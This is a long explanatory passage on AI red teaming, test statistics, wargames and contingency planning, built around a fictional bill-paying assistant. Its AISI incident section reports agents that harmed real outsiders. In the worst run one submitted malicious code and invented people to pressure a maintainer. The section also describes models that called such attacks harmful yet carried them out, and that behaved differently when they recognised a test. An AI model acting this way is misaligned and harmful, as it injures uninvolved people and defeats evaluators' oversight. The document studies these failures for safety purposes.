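What red teams look for depends partly on who does the testing and what standing they have. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red-team work on generative AI in China, including in-house testers, outside contractors, product managers and university researchers. They found that organisations marginalised some vulnerable testers and rarely built their tests around real users. They also found that subtler risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. They trace much of this to organisational resistance and inertia.

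A sample of 17 people, some of whom recruited one another, cannot show how common these problems are. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had done the work for less than a year, so they may be poor judges of what their managers were thinking. Their inexperience is also informative, because if companies give this job to newcomers, the person who finds a serious flaw may be the one least able to delay a launch.

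Majumdar and colleagues note that long exposure to harmful material and hostile thinking can harm testers psychologically. They also note that many employees who test models have little training in language, culture, law or ethics. As a result, English-speaking engineers might not think to test the bill-paying assistant with a bill in Polish, even if their testing is otherwise thorough.

Outsiders have a harder time checking these tests because companies have commercial incentives to keep them private, and because publishing the details may help attackers as well as reveal trade secrets. But CSET found that workshop participants of every background wanted more openness, and it recommends that a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publish good practices for common cases. It also discusses making developers liable for harm, which would give them a reason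 to test well, but it notes that liability would not necessarily make them publish their results and that the harm from an AI system's outputs is often hard to quantify. Harm from the bill-paying assistant is easier to quantify than most, because a wrong payment has an amount and a date.

### What ten thousand clean tests can show

Suppose testers try a product 10,000 times and see no failures. That sounds reassuring, and under strict conditions one can calculate how reassuring it is. The tests must be independent of one another, and they must be representative, which means that the testers drew them at random from the uses the product will actually meet. If each use then has a probability $p$ of failing, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

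$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

The bound is therefore about 3 failures in 10,000 uses. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three: after $n$ clean tests, the bound is roughly $3/n$. For a product with 10 million uses a day,

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0003 = 3{,}000$$

so the clean run is still compatible with 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot establish that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the testers would need about 30 million clean tests.

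The same problem applies to the smaller bill-paying assistant. At a million bills a month, 10,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out 300 wrong payments a month. Even if the app got one bill in 10,000 wrong, the testers would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 trials.

Real tests seldom satisfy even these conditions. Suppose a program produces the 10,000 tests by making 100 small variations on each of 100 sample bills. If all the variations on a bill succeed or fail together, the firm has effectively run only 100 tests, and the upper bound is about 3 percent. The firm would learn more from testing 1,000 unrelated bills, even though it would run a tenth as many tests.

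Adversarial testers deliberately pick inputs that look likely to cause trouble, and after a success they try similar inputs to see how far the trouble extends. If 80 of 400 forged invoices get through, the failure rate for those 400 forgeries is 20 percent. That rate doesn't apply to a customer's ordinary mail, or even to forgeries in general, since real fraudsters may be cleverer or lazier than the testers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a 2024 paper, argues more generally that testers can make statistical predictions about tasks from the same set as the ones they tried, but that it is unclear how far a result carries over to another context.

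To get from a test to an expected number of failures, the firm needs to know how often attacks occur. Let $s$ be the share of uses that are hostile, $a$ the failure rate on hostile uses and $b$ the failure rate on ordinary ones. The overall rate is

$$r = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

Suppose $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.0001$, again invented figures, for a product with 10 million uses a day. If one use in 100,000 is hostile, attacks cause 20 failures a day and ordinary use causes about 1,000. If fraudsters hear that the product is an easy target and the hostile share rises to one in 1,000, attacks cause 2,000 failures a day. The red team roughly measured $a$, but the hostile share, $s$, depends on what fraudsters decide to do.

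A single successful probe proves that a failure can happen, whereas any number of unsuccessful attempts leaves open the chance that a better attacker would have succeeded. Probes can also show how a failure comes about and how much effort it takes. Effort matters because an attacker can try again. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate that would be tolerable for accidents may therefore be too high when a fraudster can keep trying.

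### When a test reaches the outside world

A test that provokes dangerous behaviour can itself do damage. Armed forces face this problem whenever they rehearse with real vehicles and weapons. They mark out a training area, brief the participants on what they may not do, keep live ammunition apart from blanks and label exercise messages as such. A white cell, the team that runs the exercise and enforces its limits, can stop it at any time. Accidents still happen, but the participants are not supposed to be the only people checking that the limits are kept.

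In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise with much weaker limits. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

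In the worst run, Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security staff did not notice unusual traffic until the morning of 28 July. They stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

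AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic confirms that internet access was then standard in AISI's cyber tests. The agents had therefore not broken out of a sealed environment, unlike OpenAI's agents, which did so in a separate incident that month. The table compares AISI's arrangements with those of a military exercise.

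| Limit | Live military exercise | AISI's test in July 2026 | AISI's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A marked training area | Open internet access | Finer network controls, and a case-by-case reason for any access |
| Instructions | A briefing on forbidden actions | No instruction to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people | Test designs that assume a model may exceed its task |
| Supervision | Controllers who can halt the exercise | General security monitoring, which raised the alarm afterwards | Monitoring during the run that can flag or block an action |

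AISI also found that it had set up the task wrongly in some runs, which gave the agent reason to think no permitted solution existed. That probably encouraged it to look elsewhere, though some agents did so even when they had what they needed. AISI says it had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough as models improved. This is a familiar way for safety rules to fail, as a decision that was reasonable when made can become wrong when conditions change.

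AISI describes the event as a "controlled evaluation". This overstates the control, since the last barrier was a stranger who read the code carefully and had never agreed to take part. AISI admits elsewhere in the same account that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes it promised and could resume most of its testing. It now follows a principle familiar to range officers, that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

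Written limits on a test are not enough if the test environment doesn't match them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests, all built by one evaluation partner, in which the company's models got into real outside systems. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

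The bill-paying firm should therefore give the test app credentials that cannot move money. Instructions saying that the bank is imaginary would not prevent a real payment if an engineer had pasted in the wrong address.

### Broad probing and the context of use

Critics of AI red teaming complain that testers collect strange prompts and alarming answers without asking who would use the answers, or for what. CSET gives the example of a model that might help a hacker. How much it helps depends on the hacker's existing skill, how the hacker uses it and the network under attack, but a test of the model alone leaves out the network. Similarly, a tester who gets the bill-paying assistant's model to write an offensive poem has learned almost nothing about the app. It matters far more whether the model can tell a reminder from a new bill, which no list of forbidden outputs would cover.

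The reply is that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know the context in which it will be used. Thousands of firms may build on the model, most of them after its release, and a broad search is the only way to find behaviour that nobody thought to specify. This is a good argument for probing broadly first, but a firm that connects the model to a bank account still has to test it in that context.

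Follow-up work on the AISI incident supports the critics on one important point. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI used simulated tools to recreate the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some trials they asked the model whether going ahead would do harm, and in others they let it carry on. After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack was harmful and outside the task. But even with 16 additions, it still attacked in every trial where it carried on with the job.

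Mythos 5 would have scored well on a test made only of questions. Six of the seven models in this part of the study showed some version of the same gap between answers and actions, often attacking in circumstances where their answers called the attack harmful. When the researchers also added a section to the summary explicitly ordering the model not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. The prohibition, which the original test lacked, therefore stopped most of the attacks but was not reliable enough to serve as the boundary.

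The problem also varies widely between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. In the 100 simulated jobs that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Of the later Claude models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

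Anthropic's newer models behaved well in the exercise, but they were also much more likely to recognise it as a test of their conduct. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the models had improved or behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty, because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might act differently with a real connection. Both difficulties undermine the sampling calculation, because tests that a model can distinguish from real use are not a representative sample of real use, however many are run.

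More realistic tests would help, but AISI found that a realistic test of a capable agent needs better containment. For ordinary products, CSET suggests releasing the product to a small group after red teaming and watching how people use it. The bill-paying firm might recruit 200 customers who know they are in a trial, limit each payment to $20 and promise to refund any mistake. If each customer had ten bills paid in a month and there were no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 15 in 10,000 for bills of that kind, provided errors are independent. The trial would reveal little about fraud, since 200 customers with a $20 payment limit would attract few fraudsters.

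## Wargames and tabletop exercises

Red teaming can show a company how its product fails, but it reveals much less about how staff will respond during a failure that nobody understands. Armed forces prepare for such situations with wargames, in which people make decisions in an invented crisis and then have to deal with the results.

*Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) sets four conditions for a wargame: human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. These conditions don't require a war, so a wargame could also be about a natural disaster or a struggle between two companies.

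### The parts of a game

The scenario describes the situation at the start and leaves out whatever a real decision-maker wouldn't know. Each player takes a role with its own powers, interests and information. Play proceeds in turns, and one turn may represent an hour or a month. At the start of a turn, the organisers give the players new information, such as a news report or a call from a bank. The players confer and decide what to do. The white cell rules on the results, tells the players, and starts the next turn from there. NATO also considers friction essential, meaning obstacles that the rules put in the players' way, such as an order taking a whole turn to arrive.

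*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) sorts games by size. In a decision game, a facilitator sets out a problem and asks people what they would do and why. The game takes an hour or two and usually needs no rulings. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to prepare. A tabletop exercise lies between the two. Participants sit in a room and talk through a scenario as it unfolds, and one facilitator can often run the exercise.

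RAND, an American research organisation, runs tabletop exercises that it calls "Day After" exercises. Participants play senior officials in a crisis. They receive a briefing, discuss what to recommend, and then receive a second briefing in which the crisis has usually worsened. In some versions, they finish by going back to a time before the crisis and asking what somebody should have done then. RAND writes both briefings in advance, so the players' decisions after the first don't change the second. This makes groups easier to compare, because they all face the same events. But the players never face the consequences of their decisions, so a "Day After" exercise barely qualifies as a wargame under the political scientists' definition.

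### Who decides what happens

Prussian officers of the 1820s used tables and dice to settle the results of moves in Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"). If a cannon fired on a line of infantry, the umpire rolled and looked up the losses. By the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement instead, because the rules were too slow for real operations. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) recounts this history as background to an experiment on how umpires reach their rulings.

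Military handbooks still offer both rigid and free adjudication. Under rigid adjudication, umpires apply fixed rules and data, which limits their bias but gives them no guidance when a player tries something the rules don't anticipate. Under free adjudication, experts decide from experience. In a semi-rigid game, the lead umpire starts from the rules but may overrule them. The *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, the French armed forces' doctrine centre, recommends rigid rules for testing a military concept and much looser ones for practising decisions and cooperation.

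A matrix game lets players attempt anything they can argue for. A player proposes an action and gives reasons why it should work, the umpire weighs these against the reasons why it shouldn't, and a die settles the matter. In the version Epstein studied, the player also states the odds of success. Under the fixed rules, a claim of 60 percent gives a target for a 20-sided die of

$$\frac{100-60}{5} + 1 = 9$$

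which 12 of the 20 faces reach. The rules then add a point for each argument in favour and subtract one for each against, up to three either way. In one case the bonus came to 2, so any roll of 7 or more would succeed and the true chance was 70 percent. The die showed 10, and the action succeeded. Epstein then gave the same action and the same roll to an AI model acting as a free umpire. It set the target at 12 with no bonus, which is a 45 percent chance, and the action failed.

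Epstein repeated this for 378 actions from nine runs of a game about OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's servers in July 2026. The umpires were two AI models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each ruled on every action more than once. When they had to start from the rulebook's target but could adjust it, they reversed 3 to 6 percent of their own outcomes on a second attempt, compared with 14 to 16 percent when they set the target themselves. A panel of four models changed 40 outcomes compared with the rulebook, but most of the changes cancelled out, so an organiser who checked only the total number of successes would have seen a rise of just 8. One of the game's four published findings rested on just 15 rulings, and how often it appeared depended on the umpire.

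Human umpires may be more or less consistent than these models. Epstein didn't measure which rulings were right, and consistent rulings can still be wrong. Still, the experiment puts some numbers on an old suspicion about umpires' influence. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming researcher whom Epstein cites, argues that the umpire is the dominant player in any game because everyone else has to accept the umpire's version of events.

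Some remedies take little effort. In one method, everyone in the room writes down the odds separately, then all reveal them at the same time. The group uses the median, so one extreme guess can't swing the result. The white cell can also record its reason for each ruling and let the players read the notes afterwards.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous case of organisers spoiling a wargame is the US military's Millennium Challenge 2002, which lasted about three weeks, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. A blue team of 350 played the American forces of 2007, and a red team of 90 played an unnamed enemy state widely taken to be Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red. General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, promised free play in which Red could win.

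*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the events from interviews with most of the senior officials involved. Blue opened with an ultimatum demanding surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first, with missiles launched from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. Within about ten minutes Blue had lost 19 ships, including its aircraft carrier. Meanwhile, real troops were waiting to carry out a live landing that had to happen within a particular 36-hour window. Kernan felt he had little choice and told the white cell to refloat the fleet.

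Van Riper set out his complaints in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon declassified part of it eleven years after a researcher asked for it, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The controllers officially counted four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship. They based that number on how many ships Blue needed to continue. At one stage the night-time rules allowed Blue, but not Red, to start a fight on land. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to his chief of staff. When Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers had Red's troops surrender on two of them. When Blue's sensors failed to find the Red commander, the controllers scripted his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August.

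This is one side's account, from a man who already had a low opinion of the concepts being tested. But Kernan's command conceded the main point in its final report, which states that the controllers had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted".

Refloating the ships was defensible, because the troops still had to carry out their landing and stopping the game in its first week would have wasted the remaining time. The blue commander, B. B. Bell, said losing his navy had taught him a great lesson, and he set up at least 20 red teams in later posts. The real fault was officials' claim afterwards that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. Under the exercise directive, the organisers were to "demonstrate and assess" the most important one. An assessment must leave open the possibility that the concept fails, unlike a demonstration, which has to succeed. A company that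 holds an exercise the week before an announced launch will be under similar pressure to show success.

### What a game can be evidence of

Organisers can also distort a game without meaning to. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, points out that umpires often work in a hurry and out of sight, with a lesson in mind for the players. A teacher who wants students to worry about nuclear escalation will design a different game from a researcher who wants to find out when escalation happens. Anyone who later uses the archived results needs to know whether the game was designed for teaching or research.

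Scholars who favor wargames argue that they resemble real decisions more closely than surveys do, because the players are often experienced officials who have to deal with one another and face the consequences of their choices. Tecott, who teaches at the US Naval War College, finds this plausible but untested. Players know that no city will be destroyed, and it is a leap to assume that they would behave the same way if one might be.

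Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise researchers to use games to explain outcomes, not to predict them. Tecott thinks they are too modest, because anyone who understands the causes of a decision should be able to predict it a little better. Running a game many times and changing one element in half of the runs, as in a controlled experiment, would justify some cautious predictions about that element's effect. The objection is fair in principle, but organisers rarely run the same game often enough for such a comparison.

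Suppose four groups play the same game and all four ask for the same thing. The calculation for clean product tests works here too. If the groups were an independent, random sample of some larger population, the 95 percent lower bound on the share $p$ of all such groups that would ask for it comes from

$$p^4 = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.47$$

A unanimous result is therefore possible even if fewer than half of all groups would agree. Even a thousand runs would establish only how people respond to the scenario, not how likely it is, because the organisers decided that it would happen.

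Games are much better at exposing gaps, and one run may be enough to find one. If a duty manager in an exercise doesn't know who is allowed to stop payments, the firm has a problem, however likely or unlikely the crisis in the scenario is. The same is true if nobody can find a piece of information, or if the players face a choice that nobody had planned for. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, an article by practitioners in War on the Rocks, similarly advises sponsors to try to learn from a game rather than prove something with it.

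### Rehearsing an AI crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour "Day After" exercises that RAND began in spring 2025. The format takes 10 to 16 players, who act as the president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 people who took part, about a third were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

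In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who carried it out. In the second turn, a week later, the advisers learn that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread around the world and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They saw no way to do both at once, so they looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres. In all four runs they wanted to shut down particular systems instead of everything, but doubted that the government could do it. Two groups discussed what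 to tell the public, and couldn't agree on whether to encourage civilians to destroy suspect machines.

Some of these results were built into the exercises. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, which guaranteed that the players would want to know it. The players discovered for themselves that their best responses ruled each other out. The second turn assumes that AI agents have escaped control, so the exercises provide no evidence of how likely that is. RAND's note-takers listened for capabilities and plans that the players wanted, including those they only implied, and nobody had to pay for any of them. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so the four runs aren't exact repetitions.

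*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the government could put pressure on the developer, though this meant admitting that it had backed a dangerous product. In the second, it lost that leverage when a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download.

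The officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem, and afterwards wanted governments to agree in advance on the threshold for a national crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model. They found that specific advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than a broad public warning.

A third set of exercises involved no attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it and asks for government support. The table compares what participants asked for in the three scenarios with what the organisers had written into them.

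| What participants wanted | Where it came up | What the scenario supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can judge an AI system for themselves | All three | Technical claims or events that officials could not check |
| Quicker ways to work with AI companies | All three | A company that owned the model or the affected systems |
| A threshold for declaring a national crisis | RAND Europe | Attacks whose scale was open to interpretation |
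| A private channel to China about a rogue AI | Robot Insurgency | An announcement that a rogue AI was responsible |
| A quick way to tell whether being first gives a lasting advantage | Two Moonshots | A race between two countries |

The wish for independent technical expertise has the best support, since it came up in response to very different threats. But all three scenarios come from one organisation and use one format, and in each the organisers left officials short of technical facts. Another think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, heard a related complaint in April 2025 at a Washington exercise about a possible loss of control at an AI company. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the institute's report, quotes an attendee who said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. That is one person's remark, though a government could easily check whether it is true.

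### Forty-three races to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about competition to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. The game tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

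In an earlier version of their paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) list twelve patterns from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams spied on one another constantly, often by stealing a rival's model. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments reacted late. Blocs formed along national lines, and the losing side sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Cooperation was difficult and usually came only when governments imposed it, but good endings almost always required it.

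These patterns come from the recollections of the game's three lead facilitators, whom an outside specialist questioned in a structured way. The facilitators had also resolved the moves, so they were partly remembering their own rulings. Several of the patterns also follow from the game's design. It puts teams in a race and gives each a stock of cyber power, so it will produce racing and cyberattacks. Its hidden, simultaneous moves also make trust difficult. The finding that companies told governments one thing and did another is more interesting, because nothing in the rules requires it.

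Gruetzemacher and colleagues intended the game mainly for teaching, and one of its stated aims is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. It may do this well, though they leave the evaluation of its effect on players to a separate study. The facilitators report that running it made them much more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Those conclusions may be sound, but almost 200 hours in an invented world are a questionable reason for reaching them. Players also brought their own politics to the game, and American participants struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

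Language models can now take a player's place in a wargame, which would make it cheaper to run a game often enough to compare results. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game run in November 2025 by the National Security Institute at George Mason University. ChatGPT 4.0, an old model even then, played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other military representatives in a five-turn crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude and released staged footage, and the attachés split over whether to press on. Specialists on Russia found the model's general approach realistic but too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or gambled on the other side backing down. Some of this caution came from the institute's instructions,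 which penalised escalation. The game shows that a model can keep experienced officers busy and divided, but it had no human red team to show whether a person would do this better or worse. A newer model would play more skilfully, but given the same instructions it would still portray Russia as they describe it.

### A two-hour exercise for the bill-paying assistant

Companies and cyber agencies run more practical exercises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that businesses use wargames to plan for supply-chain disruptions and cyberattacks but rarely publish the results in academic journals. In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held a tabletop exercise with AI companies about a security incident involving an AI system. It held another that September and used both to write a guide to sharing information about such incidents.

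The firm behind the bill-paying assistant could run a similar exercise in an afternoon with nine people. It should test a single decision, and the obvious one is whether to stop payments for all customers, because the firm has only one stop button and can't reverse a payment after it has been sent.

It is four o'clock on a Friday. In the past hour 12 customers have complained that the app paid a small bill to an account their supplier doesn't recognise. The account numbers had changed, so the app should have asked the customers to confirm, but they say it never did. Fraudsters may have found a way around the check, or the software may be faulty.

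Four employees play the duty manager, an engineer, the head of customer support and the person who deals with the bank. The chief executive is in the room but may not speak during the first turn, because in the scenario they are on a flight. An outsider, preferably someone who has worked in a bank, answers for both the bank and the developer of the rented model, and should reply no faster or more frankly than they really would. Another outsider plays the customers and the people waiting for their money. A controller acts as the white cell, and one person only takes notes.

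| Minutes | What happens | What the note-taker writes down |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The controller explains the scenario and the limits, including no real payments and no calls to anyone outside the room | Which facts about the app each player already knows |
| 10–45 | Turn 1: each player privately writes "stop" or "continue" with a reason, then the group talks and somebody decides | The private answers, questions nobody could answer, who decided and when |
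| 45–50 | The controller works out the result | The ruling and the reason for it |
| 50–85 | Turn 2: it is Saturday morning, and the chief executive has landed | Who changed their mind and why, and any dispute about who is in charge |
| 85–120 | Discussion, with the most junior player speaking first | Each change the firm will make, with a name and a date |

The second turn should depend on the first, unlike in RAND's format. The controller can prepare a simple rule with invented figures. The app pays about 1,400 bills an hour. While the fault lasts, one payment in 200 goes to the wrong account, at an average of $120, and one delayed bill in 50 leads to a late fee or a cancelled service. Over the 16 hours until the second turn, about 22,000 bills fall due. If the players let the app run, about 110 customers lose a total of about $13,000. If they stop it at once, no more payments go to the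 wrong account, but about 440 customers face a fee or lose a service.

On Saturday the developer says that it updated the model on Thursday night, and that the new version sometimes misreads a changed account number as the old one. If payments are still running, a newspaper has called. If they have stopped, a customer's car insurance has lapsed and her daughter is on the phone. The players must now decide whether to stop or restart payments, and what to tell everyone.

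The firm can't conclude from this exercise that stopping the app does more harm than leaving it on, because the controller made up both rates and different ones would reverse the answer. If the players ask for the real rates and the engineer doesn't know them, the firm can learn that nobody does. It can also learn whether the duty manager felt entitled to stop the app or spent twenty minutes trying to reach a chief executive who was on a flight. The players may well ask to keep paying only those bills whose account numbers haven't changed. RAND's players wanted a similar selective shutdown for a whole country. The app has no such setting, but an engineer could start building one soon after the exercise.

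The private answers matter because discussion tends to hide disagreement. If three of the four employees wrote "continue" and the group then stopped the app within a minute of the manager speaking, the note-taker has a record of disagreement that the final decision alone would not show. The reasons are worth keeping longer than the decision because the next incident will differ in its details.

A few weeks later, the firm should repeat the exercise with different staff and a different cause, such as a fraudster who has taken over a supplier's e-mail account. If the second group also can't say who may stop payments, the firm can't blame the first scenario or its participants. The exercise also gives the firm a first trial of its emergency plan, if it has one.

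## Contingency planning and conditional commitments

A contingency plan sets out what to do if a particular event happens. Armed forces write them to save time they may need later. If the enemy blows up a bridge, for example, a staff that has already identified another crossing does not lose hours looking for one. AI developers have adopted a more public version of the idea. They announce in advance that if their models reach a stated level of ability, they will add particular safeguards or stop.

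### Branches, sequels and decision points

American joint doctrine calls prepared alternatives branches and sequels, and NATO uses the terms in much the same sense. A branch is an option, built into the plan, for changing course during the operation. A sequel is a prepared next operation that depends on how the current one ends. For a brigade advancing on a town across a river, the staff might prepare a branch for crossing at a ford further north if the enemy destroys the bridge. They might also prepare one sequel for chasing the enemy if it abandons the town, and another for digging in if the brigade takes the town but is too worn down to go on.

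A decision point is a place or moment at which planners expect the commander to face a choice. For each one, the staff lists what the commander will need to know, which US doctrine calls the commander's critical information requirements. These may concern the enemy or the ground, such as whether a bridge is still standing, or the commander's own force, such as whether it has fuel for a longer route. The staff assigns someone to find each answer and works out the latest time it would still be useful.

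Suppose enemy reinforcements could reach the bridge in ten hours. The brigade's reserve needs four hours to get there first, deciding and passing the order takes one hour, and a scout's report takes half an hour. The scouts must therefore spot the reinforcements within

$$10 - 4 - 1 - 0.5 = 4.5$$

hours. If they spot them in the sixth hour, their report will be perfectly accurate and the reserve will arrive too late.

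The basic parts of a decision point are a trigger, an observer who watches for it, a decider, a prepared action and a deadline. The plan sets when the commander must decide and on what information, but the commander doesn't have to take the prepared action.

### Fallbacks in a fixed order

Soldiers prepare a ranked list of four communication methods, known as PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency), and sometimes do the same for supplies or transport. A patrol might use an encrypted radio, then a satellite phone, then an ordinary mobile phone, then a messenger on foot. Everyone learns the order beforehand, so that two units that lose contact will switch to the same method. The methods also need to fail for different reasons, because two radios that depend on one relay station will both stop working if the station fails.

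The firm behind the bill-paying assistant could write such a list in case its rented model breaks down. The primary method is the model it uses now, and the alternate is a model from a different developer. An older version of the current model would be a cheaper alternate, but a failure of the developer's servers would disable both. The contingency method is ordinary software, with no AI model, that pays only bills whose payee, account number and amount match last month's. In an emergency, the app stops paying and sends each customer a list of unpaid bills. The firm must also specify who may switch the app to a method further down the list.

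### Assumption-based planning

Planners can prepare branches only for failures they have thought of. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed to help the US Army find more of these failures. The Army had been trying to plan up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends. That works tolerably in a stable world, but the Soviet Union had just collapsed and the future was hard to predict. RAND's method starts from the assumptions behind an existing plan, which planners can examine today. It has five steps, and the bill-paying firm could apply all of them to its assumption that users check payments before approving them.

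The planners begin by finding the important assumptions. An assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do. It is important, or "load-bearing" as planners now prefer to say, if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. Few organisations write down all their assumptions, so planners have to look for them in documents and interviews. The firm's assumption about checking is clearly load-bearing. An assumption that most people open the app in the evening is not, because if it proved false, the firm would just send its reminders at another time.

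Next, the planners ask which assumptions could fail within the period they are planning for. They look for "elements of change", meaning events or conditions that differ from today's, could plausibly arise in that period and bear on the plan. Nobody has to predict that they will happen. Over two years, the firm might list these:

- The app handles more kinds of bills, so users see more requests and read each one less carefully.
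- Fraudsters use AI to copy a landlord's invoices exactly, so that checking no longer helps.
- Users let another AI assistant on the phone approve payments for them.

The last would break the assumption completely while leaving the firm's records looking normal, because every payment would still carry an approval.

In the third step, the planners define signposts, which are observable events or thresholds showing that an assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from someone's attempt to mislead. The time users take to tap "yes" is easy to measure, but an AI assistant could make this measure misleading by waiting ten seconds before tapping. The altered-bill test suggested earlier would provide a better signpost. Each month the firm could send 200 volunteers one bill with a changed account number and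 treat 20 or more approvals as a warning.

Even this signpost is unreliable near its threshold. If volunteers would approve 5 percent of altered bills, the chance of a false warning in any month is below 1 percent. If they would approve 15 percent, the chance of a warning is about 98 percent. But if the true rate is exactly 10 percent, the chance is only slightly better than even, and the firm could spend months arguing about whether it has crossed the threshold it set.

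The fourth step is to take shaping actions, which are attempts to control whether the assumption fails. Besides adding the clearer confirmation screen from the pre-mortem, the firm could ask users to type the last four digits of a new account number and cut the number of routine requests so that the remaining ones stand out. If an assumption's failure would be good news, planners can also try to make it more likely.

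The fifth step, hedging actions, prepares for the assumption to fail despite the earlier steps. The planners imagine a plausible world in which it has already failed and ask what they would wish they had done. For the firm, that is a world where everybody approves everything. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 customers a month receive a forged invoice for $600. If nine in ten reject it, customers lose $6,000 a month. If nobody checks, they lose $60,000. The firm would then want a refund fund, a service that compares the payee's name with the name on the account, and a switch that delays every first payment to a new account by a day. It can build the switch now and leave it off until it is needed.

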